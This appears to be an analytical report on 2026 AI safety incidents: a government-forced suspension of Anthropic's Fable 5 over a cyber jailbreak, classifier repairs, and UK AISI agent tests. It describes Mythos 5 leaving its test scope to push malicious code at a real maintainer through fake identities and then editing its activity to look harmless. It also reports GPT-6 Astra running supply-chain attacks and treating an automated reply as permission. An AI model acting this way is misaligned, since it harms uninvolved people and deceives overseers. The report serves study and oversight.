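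Accounts of the next day differ. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. According to Fortune, a person who knew Anthropic's side of the dispute said that officials had abruptly set a 90-minute deadline for taking the model down, and that the company had heard nothing of a national security threat until then. Both accounts could be true if officials spent a day describing the problem as a faulty safeguard and then set the 90 minutes as a final deadline. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that "Dario refused". Amodei reportedly argued in calls with the administration that the bypass Amazon had found was narrow.

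The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls.

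Export controls are an odd remedy for a jailbreak because they restrict who may use a product, while a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and left the weakness open to every American user.

The order makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign governments. Financial Express, citing Semafor, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's method, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access with it and that it blocks its products inside China. Good evidence that a hostile group was using the bypass would be a strong argument for acting within hours, even if the outputs seen so far were minor.

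### The safety margin

The seriousness of the bypass depends partly on what Fable 5 was supposed to block. Much cybersecurity work is dual use, meaning attackers and defenders need the same skills.

Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories. It published the list in early July, after the model's return, and Mitchell (2026) covered it on 4 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

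| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
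| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

Anthropic calls the partial blocking of the last two categories its safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes, and one set to block only clearly dangerous requests would let some dangerous ones through. Anthropic therefore also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a request must look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

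Anthropic also uses the margin to sort jailbreaks by how far they get:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to something inside the margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous request. The answer is very unlikely to do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic typically rates these as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker cannot do much else with them.
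- A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind.

By 30 June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

This design is sensible because a trick that moves the boundary a little exposes only requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution. The margin doesn't protect against a universal jailbreak, which bypasses it entirely. Blocking more harmless material also means that people will more often get some of it through and report a successful bypass. An official who hears only that researchers have bypassed the safeguards can't tell which kind of jailbreak they found.

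### The dispute over severity

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and get past their guardrails, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Sacks wrote that the jailbreak came from "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, and that a company known for AI safety should not have dismissed it. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

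There is a reasonable argument for the government's caution. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards keep the public from using those skills, so a gap in them could matter more than a similar gap in a weaker model's safeguards.

Anthropic answered that Amazon had not reached those skills. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that many less capable ones could also identify them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had said in its earlier statement that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without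 a bypass.

If these tests are accurate, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But it named the models, so Amazon and the government, which both had the report, could have repeated the comparison.

However, the comparison was a poor test of whether Amazon's prompts would also release Fable 5's more unusual abilities, because the flaws in Amazon's examples were easy enough for Haiku to exploit one of them. A better test would apply the method to code with vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic may have run such a test, since it wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it described only the comparison on Amazon's examples.

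The exploit code also weakens Anthropic's case. On 12 June the company said the demonstration it had seen found "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", using a technique that essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It disclosed the exploit code 18 days later, though it may not have seen that part of the evidence at first. In its July list, Anthropic puts exploit development in the high-risk category and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that standard, Fable 5 produced something outside the safety margin, even though a much weaker model could have produced it too. Anthropic's description of the work as "routine" and defensive therefore seems a little generous.

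Anthropic's strongest argument was about consistency. It said that if regulators recalled models over every narrow potential jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything new. The handling of GPT-5.5 supports this. The US government did not withdraw that model, although OpenAI had released it when UK AISI had not verified the fix for a universal jailbreak. Any difference in capability between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 doesn't seem large enough to explain why officials treated them so differently. GPT-5.5 had done almost as well as Mythos Preview in UK AISI's simulated network attack, and Anthropic's cyber tests put Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview.

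On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the finding did not justify a worldwide suspension. Officials may have had better evidence that they did not share, perhaps about foreign use. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical grounds, and said the order met none of those conditions.

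### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the report, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour it described. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company said that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

Without that second claim, 99% would be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that exactly 1% of attempts succeed and that each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

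1 − 0.99ⁿ

This passes 50% at 69 attempts, which an automated script could make quickly unless Anthropic banned the account first. The repair therefore depends heavily on the answers that still get through being useless. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts it made, how many pieces of code it tested, or how it judged the answers. It also gave no figure for variants of the technique, which an attacker would try next.

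When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes instead to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had used to show that the bypass was harmless, because it could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Someone who repeats Amazon's experiment may therefore get much the same results from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right about the bypass's severity, the classifier made very little difference to what an attacker could do. It would matter much more if the bypass could have given attackers access to Fable 5's stronger skills, as the government presumably feared.

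The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is much of what people use Fable 5 for. Anthropic did not say how much more often, but it promised to refine the classifier, as it had done with others.

The dates are unusually clear for a repair of this kind:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon raises its findings with senior officials |
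| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

If Anthropic learned of the bypass around 11 June, the time to fix was about 20 days. The engineering may have taken much less, since Anthropic had estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. It has not said when this adjustment was ready, and some of the 20 days probably went on testing and negotiation. The public was exposed for only the first few days, because Fable 5 was offline for the rest. OpenAI, by contrast, had kept ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on sale while it repaired them.

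### CAISI's part

The Commerce Department formally made the decision and issued the order, but CAISI, which is part of the department, was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer reported that in practice the decision came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

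CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the outcome. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the White House first responded. The model was already offline by then, so apparently the experts best placed to say how serious the bypass was did not get their main chance to do so until after the withdrawal.

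Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public record shows no such government retest for the vulnerabilities CAISI itself found in ChatGPT Agent. But the verdict was reported by Anthropic, which had an interest in a favorable one. Anthropic gave no results and did not say whether CAISI had only repeated Amazon's technique or had also tried to find new ones. CAISI's own report would be better evidence, but according to Transformer, the ban on publishing its assessments dates from that same month.

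The wording covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones. If Anthropic reported it fairly, CAISI thought the suspended model's protections were already extraordinarily strong, which is closer to Anthropic's position in June than to the White House's. This assessment is compatible with Amazon's finding, since a strong safeguard can still have a narrow gap, but it makes the suspension harder to defend on technical grounds.

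### What forced the pace

Anthropic described this bypass as minor and had no technical reason to treat it as an emergency. Earlier in the year, it had admitted taking longer than it hoped to deal with jailbreaks from its bounty programme. The order changed its priorities, because the company could not sell its best model to anyone until the government was satisfied.

The timing made this worse for the company. Bove noted that it had recently filed for a stock market listing, after a May funding round valued it at $965 billion, and was racing OpenAI to go public. It also relied on federal contracts, and the Defense Department had already declared it a supply-chain risk that year. Investors would have had good reason to worry that the government could take the company's main product offline.

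Transformer reported that pressure to settle also came from inside the government, where Bessent and Wiles pushed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. On 26 June, officials let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Although the dispute was about a jailbreak, the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This fits a concern about who was using the model, since Anthropic had vetted the Mythos users and the government had approved them. The same day, OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 that was also limited to partners known to the government.

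It is hard to tell how much the classifier contributed to the lifting of the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the decision in a post on X. He wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove. This could refer to the classifier or to the wider promises Anthropic made on 30 June. The company offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic needed its product back, so it had reason to offer all of this even if the bypass was minor, and the classifier let both sides say they had fixed the problem.

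Within three weeks of the suspension, Anthropic produced a targeted repair, had a government body test it and put it into service. This case is a poor guide to how quickly developers will act on other findings. Anthropic's speed depended far more on the order that took the model off the market than on how dangerous the weakness was, and few other findings will come with such an order.

### Later changes to the safeguards

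When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. Most changes over the following two months, however, loosened the safeguards.

The first was in biology. At launch, Fable 5 had passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain a symptom with far fewer interruptions. Requests about research and development in the life sciences still went to a less capable model.

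Anthropic changed the cyber safeguards on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said the model could be used to discover software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic specified that this applied to vulnerabilities in source code. Requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and searching for flaws in compiled programs still went to an Opus model.

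Anthropic was therefore letting people do openly most of what Amazon's technique had achieved, two months after training a classifier to block that technique. This supports its claim in June that finding such flaws was mainly defensive work. It also goes further than the company's position in July, when it still aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not. Anthropic did not repeat that limit when it announced Fable 5.1, but it kept the block on exploits, which covers the more worrying part of Amazon's report.

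Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. Some of that reduction comes from permitting a kind of request that Anthropic used to block, though better classifiers may also contribute. The company did not separate the two effects.

Anthropic also relaxed its rule on keeping data. In June it had defended keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days as a way to study and stop jailbreaks, despite the harm to its relations with customers. From September, eligible business customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without data retention while Anthropic prepared a system that would keep the data on the customers' own cloud infrastructure. Until that system is ready, Anthropic has less data to review if one of those customers' accounts is misused.

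Anthropic's claim about jailbreaks also changed. In June it said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. In September it said that it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5, a model released between the two statements. Critical is the top grade on the severity scale that Anthropic drafted in July, and breadth is only one of the four things the scale measures. A universal jailbreak that was hard to use or discover might get a lower grade, so the September claim does not rule one out.

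Two outside organisations, which Anthropic did not name in its announcement, tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and Gray Swan ran automated attacks on the safeguards. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before the release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of the stricter safeguards, but it apparently did not test the looser ones before they reached the public.

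## UK tests of agents, July to September 2026: findings about behaviour and about the tests themselves

In July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI test targeted real people and organisations unconnected to the test, without an attacker directing them. The weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, by contrast, were dangerous only if a person exploited them. The subject was already urgent because OpenAI's agents had broken out of an internal evaluation that month and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

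### The July evaluation

To compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into, UK AISI ran seven models on them between 25 and 28 July, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the models live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs.

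These rates are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. Some later runs might have stayed within bounds if earlier ones had.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The developers it targeted had no connection to the test. The agent picked them because of coincidental matches it found while exploring, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

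The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected that it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. Sol's actions involved accounts with outside services, and it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admitted that several cases had come close to causing harm and that human vigilance had prevented it.

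### Detection and disclosure

On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

The response was quick, but the hour is counted from the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, so agents had up to three days on the open internet before anyone noticed. UK AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran.

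OpenAI says UK AISI told it about the discovery on 3 August, six days after making it. The public learned the next day, when the institute published its report and both developers responded. The report doesn't give the date UK AISI told Anthropic. Six days seems long, even though the institute had a lot of transcripts to read and presumably wanted to get the facts right, because other testers could have been running the same models under similar conditions. Irregular, a private testing company, was doing so, and on 29 July it told OpenAI that the developer's models had reached the internet from a test meant to be offline and had broken into a real website.

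Anthropic said it halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July, but UK AISI started running Mythos 5 two days later. Both can be true if the halt applied only to companies testing on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic had reason to start with those companies because of its own incidents, four of which it traced to evaluations built by a single partner. Claude was told in those evaluations that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. UK AISI ran its own exercise and may have kept its existing access to the model.

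The other possibility is that Anthropic meant the halt to cover UK AISI, but it didn't take effect in time. In that case the incident was avoidable. Neither organisation seems to have said publicly which explanation is correct.

### A fault in the models and a fault in the test

Simon Willison was surprised that UK AISI had put no network limits on the agents. Given the missing limits and classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

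UK AISI's account supports much of this criticism. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but didn't tell them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. It had good reason to do so earlier, because on 21 July, four days before the runs began, it had published a post reporting that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

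But the setup doesn't fully explain the behaviour. In some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The prompt also named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack. Deceiving a stranger who maintains free software is far outside that scope, and an agent shouldn't need an explicit ban to avoid doing it. The five models that stayed in bounds were tested under the same conditions, although some of them may just have been less capable of causing trouble.

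The two faults need separate fixes. Closing off the test protects outsiders from the next model that behaves this way, but it doesn't change the model for anyone else who runs it. UK AISI noted that the configurations it tested were not commercially available, which is reassuring about use by the general public but less so about use by the developers themselves and by the vetted organisations that have Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

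### What changed in the tests

UK AISI announced that teams would have to justify internet access instead of having it by default. It began building finer network controls and live monitoring that could block out-of-scope actions, and it added checks that each task could be solved by the intended route. It also worked with GitHub, the platform the agents had used, to remove what they had left behind and notify the affected users. By the time of its report, it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of older evaluations for similar behaviour.

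Some evidence suggests that the changes to containment were put into practice. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra completed in every uninterrupted run. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute had kept the internet off throughout. The institute also monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the test, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

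Even so, a configuration error in that test started both models further inside the simulated network than the researchers had planned, and the new checks evidently didn't catch it. Because the internet was off, the mistake only made the results harder to interpret, whereas the mistakes in July had affected people outside the test. Good containment should limit the effects of configuration errors in this way, since people will keep making them. Turning off the internet does make the test somewhat less realistic, because real attackers have access to it.

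OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it handles outside testing, but its post set no new rules. The review would cover how to identify risky evaluations, when to allow internet access or reduced safeguards, when to stop a test, and how quickly testers should report an incident. The last point would address the six-day delay. OpenAI planned to involve government institutes, other developers and private evaluators.

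Anthropic's halt was the more drastic step. The company also searched for further cases by scanning its transcripts for signs of internet access, then having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI used its experience from July to design a test, and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model in September. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult cyber challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and someone appears to have left internet access on by accident. The test checks whether the agent will attempt a supply-chain attack without being asked. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other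 people use.

This time, another language model wrote every response the agent received, and no command reached an actual network. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and left OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

GPT-5.5 never carried out such an attack on an out-of-scope target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, because models sometimes ran out of turns at an earlier stage.

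The headline of that article needs some qualification, because the instructions in the main test listed the networks in scope but didn't expressly forbid everything else. The researchers then took the 10 scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, which is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions for agents. The remaining four runs are harder to excuse than the original 26 because the instructions now expressly ruled out unlisted networks.

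In the same 10 scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the older models never asked. Astra always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. Asking is better than not asking, provided that a person answers. If nobody is available to answer, the operator could at least set the automatic reply to refuse permission.

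### OpenAI's account of the same model

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. At launch, the company said Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, as quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In the system card, OpenAI called Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and credited improvements ranging from the choice of training data to grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also reported that Astra was much less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

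Both sets of results could be accurate. UK AISI wrote its scenarios to draw out one kind of misconduct, in situations where a persistent agent had few legitimate options left. A model can improve in ordinary work and get worse in such situations. Socket complained that OpenAI had omitted the outside findings from its launch announcement, though they were in the system card.

OpenAI knew of the problem before the release, because the card included results from an early version of the UK test. The public documents don't describe any change as a response to it. The training improvements were presumably already in the model that UK AISI tested, so they can't have been a fix for the problem. In August, before the release, OpenAI said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training", as quoted on the blog thezvi. That requirement is general and predates UK AISI's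 published findings on Astra.

OpenAI's main response to the finding seems to be the classifiers, which UK AISI thought would probably have blocked much of the behaviour had they been on. They protect the public, but they offer little protection in the settings where the July incidents took place, because testers had deliberately switched them off.

The main weakness of the UK result is that Astra often suspected a simulation. A model's attack on targets it believes are fake is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the increase over Sol, but they are still worried because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. It also gave false reasons for its suspicions. In one run, it miscounted a 64-character string as having 63 characters and concluded that the string was fake. The attack was outside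 the scope set by the instructions, whether or not the target was real.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked

In October UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a closer study of the July incident. It examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real person because of an honest mistake. During the incident, the model's reasoning had described the maintainer as a simulated character.

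The researchers went back to the point just before the attack. On long tasks, an agent's software periodically condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

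After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded, since a simpler question about whether the maintainer was real showed it clearly in only three models.

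Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. An honest mistake should have disappeared as the evidence accumulated. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments about the maintainer, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. Every one they observed supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Motivated reasoning is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not show what caused the behaviour.

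They also ran the 100-scenario test on eight models. The table gives the share of runs in which each tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target.

| Model | September report | October report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not included | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not included | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not included | 1% |
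| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not included | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not included | 0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but their reasoning for holding back differed. Opus 5.5's was mostly that the attack was harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore have carried out the attack.

### Repairing behaviour and checking the repair

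Anthropic appears to have fixed the problem between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise an evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often and then tended not to attack.

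Testers can rerun an old attack to check that a jailbreak is blocked, but they can't check for a behavioural tendency by replaying a single input, because the tendency appears in only some runs and depends on the situation.

Numbers alone make a clean result weaker than it looks. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

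Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 500 clean runs, the size of the full September test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. That rate would mean 60 incidents across 10,000 real tasks of the same kind. More runs would narrow the range, but they wouldn't help with a model that behaves well only when a task looks like a test.

The repair is also slower. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that favours finishing the task, but call their evidence indirect because they couldn't see how the developers had trained the models. If they are right, the developer has to change what it rewards and retrain the model, which could make it give up too easily. In the meantime, the practical option is to limit what the agent can reach. Cutting off its internet access works the same day and is easy to check, so UK AISI could repair its test much faster than anyone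 could repair Mythos 5.

Records of real use are probably the best way to find out whether retraining has worked, since models have less reason to suspect they are being tested. Anthropic took a step towards this by searching its own transcripts, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a bad justification can also fool the monitor. They cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. UK AISI has been giving its July transcripts to METR for independent review.

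## How fast the fixes were, and what kind of fixes they were

UK AISI stopped its misbehaving agents within an hour of noticing them, while retraining Mythos 5 to behave better was bound to take much longer. Repair times in the other cases, where published, vary just as widely, partly because the weaknesses needed different kinds of repair and partly because the times are measured from different starting points.

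### The cases side by side

"Time to find" in the table is how long the testers took to develop a working attack. In the last two rows, it is how long the behaviour went on before anyone noticed. "Probably" marks an inference.

| Case | Who found it | Before or after release | Time to find | Time to fix | Kind of fix | Who retested it | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, two software flaws | CAISI | After | Not disclosed | One business day or less | Probably a software patch | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
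| OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK AISI | Mostly before | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Configuration changes, classifier retraining, changes to enforcement | UK AISI, in repeated rounds | OpenAI, partly confirmed by a UK AISI researcher |
| Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and UK AISI | Both | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Patches and an architectural redesign | Probably bounty participants | Anthropic |
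| GPT-5.5, cyber safeguards | UK AISI | Before | Six hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | UK AISI tried but could not | OpenAI and UK AISI |
| GPT-5.6, cyber safeguards | UK AISI | Before | Often within hours | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for the final version | OpenAI |
| Fable 5, cyber safeguards | Amazon | After | Not disclosed | About 20 days | Withdrawal of access, then a new classifier | CAISI | Anthropic and the press |
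| UK AISI's own test setup | UK AISI | Not applicable | Up to three days | Within an hour, to stop the runs | Withdrawal of access, then network limits | Not disclosed | UK AISI |
| Mythos 5, attacks on real targets | UK AISI | After a limited release | Up to three days | Not disclosed | Probably model retraining | UK AISI, without a clear answer | UK AISI |

Of the 32 table cells for time to find, time to fix, kind of fix and retesting, 14 are marked "Not disclosed". Time to fix has the most gaps, with five of eight entries missing. Only one of the other three, OpenAI's one business day, is a repair time stated by a developer. Another is UK AISI's figure for stopping its own test. The third, 20 days for Fable 5, is counted from Amazon's warning to officials to the model's return, because Anthropic has not said when it first heard of the bypass.

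The records of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 repairs have one gap each, fewer than for any other repair, and Fable 5's dates are by far the clearest. Another company found the weakness in Fable 5, and the public knows the dates because a government order took the model off the market, so the testing system doesn't deserve credit for this record.

The evidence from retesting is weaker than the retesting column suggests. Mythos 5 is the only model for which the retester published its own numbers, and UK AISI would not attribute the improvement to a fix. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks itself, which is weaker evidence than an outside retest.

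### When the clock starts

A time to fix is a subtraction:

time to fix = date the repair takes effect − date the clock starts

The repair of ChatGPT Agent gives three very different answers depending on the second date. OpenAI published neither date, but the joint work took place in July 2025 and CAISI found the flaws after the release on 17 July. If the repair also came in July, the possibilities are:

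- From CAISI's report of a working attack, one business day or less.
- From CAISI's discovery of the flaws, anything up to two weeks. CAISI first thought them useless to an attacker and had to do more work before it had an attack to report.
- From the public notice on 12 September, somewhere between minus 43 and minus 57 days, because the repair came first.

The time from report to fix is the fairest measure of a developer, which can't repair flaws it hasn't heard about. The time from discovery to fix is a better measure of the risk to users, since someone else could have found the same flaws while CAISI was still deciding whether they mattered. Because the flaws were announced only after they were fixed, attackers could not use the announcement to exploit them. But people who had used the agent in July also waited at least six weeks to hear that someone might have been able to impersonate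 them.

For Fable 5, the choice of start date makes little difference to the repair time. The repair took 22 days from the model's release (the earliest that Amazon could have found the bypass in the public product), 20 days from the warning to officials and 19 days from the suspension. However, the public could use the vulnerable version for only about three days. ChatGPT Agent was repaired much faster, but its users may have been exposed for longer.

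### Whether the quick fixes were the shallow ones

One way to rank repairs is by how much of the system the developer has to change. From shallowest to deepest, with the times available, the ranking is roughly this:

- Withdrawal of access. UK AISI did this within an hour of its alert, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day the order arrived.
- Configuration change. OpenAI closed several gaps in its biological moderation this way but gave no times.
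- Software patch. OpenAI took one business day or less over ChatGPT Agent, if a patch is what it used.
- Classifier retraining. Anthropic took about 20 days over Fable 5, having estimated a year earlier that such work often takes one to ten.
- Architectural redesign. Anthropic expected this to take weeks to months and has not published how long its redesign took.
- Model retraining. No developer has given a time, either for Mythos 5 or for the Atlas browser agent that OpenAI retrained in December 2025.

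As one would expect, the shallow fixes seem to be the faster ones. But this is based on only four measured times, two of which are for switching something off, and there are no measured times for the fifth and sixth kinds of fix. The 20 days for Fable 5 also include talks with the government, so the retraining itself might have taken about as long as a careful software patch.

The effect of urgency on how fast a flaw was fixed is also hard to separate from the effect of the flaw's depth. OpenAI knew of an attack that could take over a user's session, and Anthropic had lost the use of its best product, so both had unusually strong reasons to hurry. A developer with a less embarrassing flaw of the same depth might take much longer. Anthropic admitted early in 2026 that it had been slower than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks from its bounty program.

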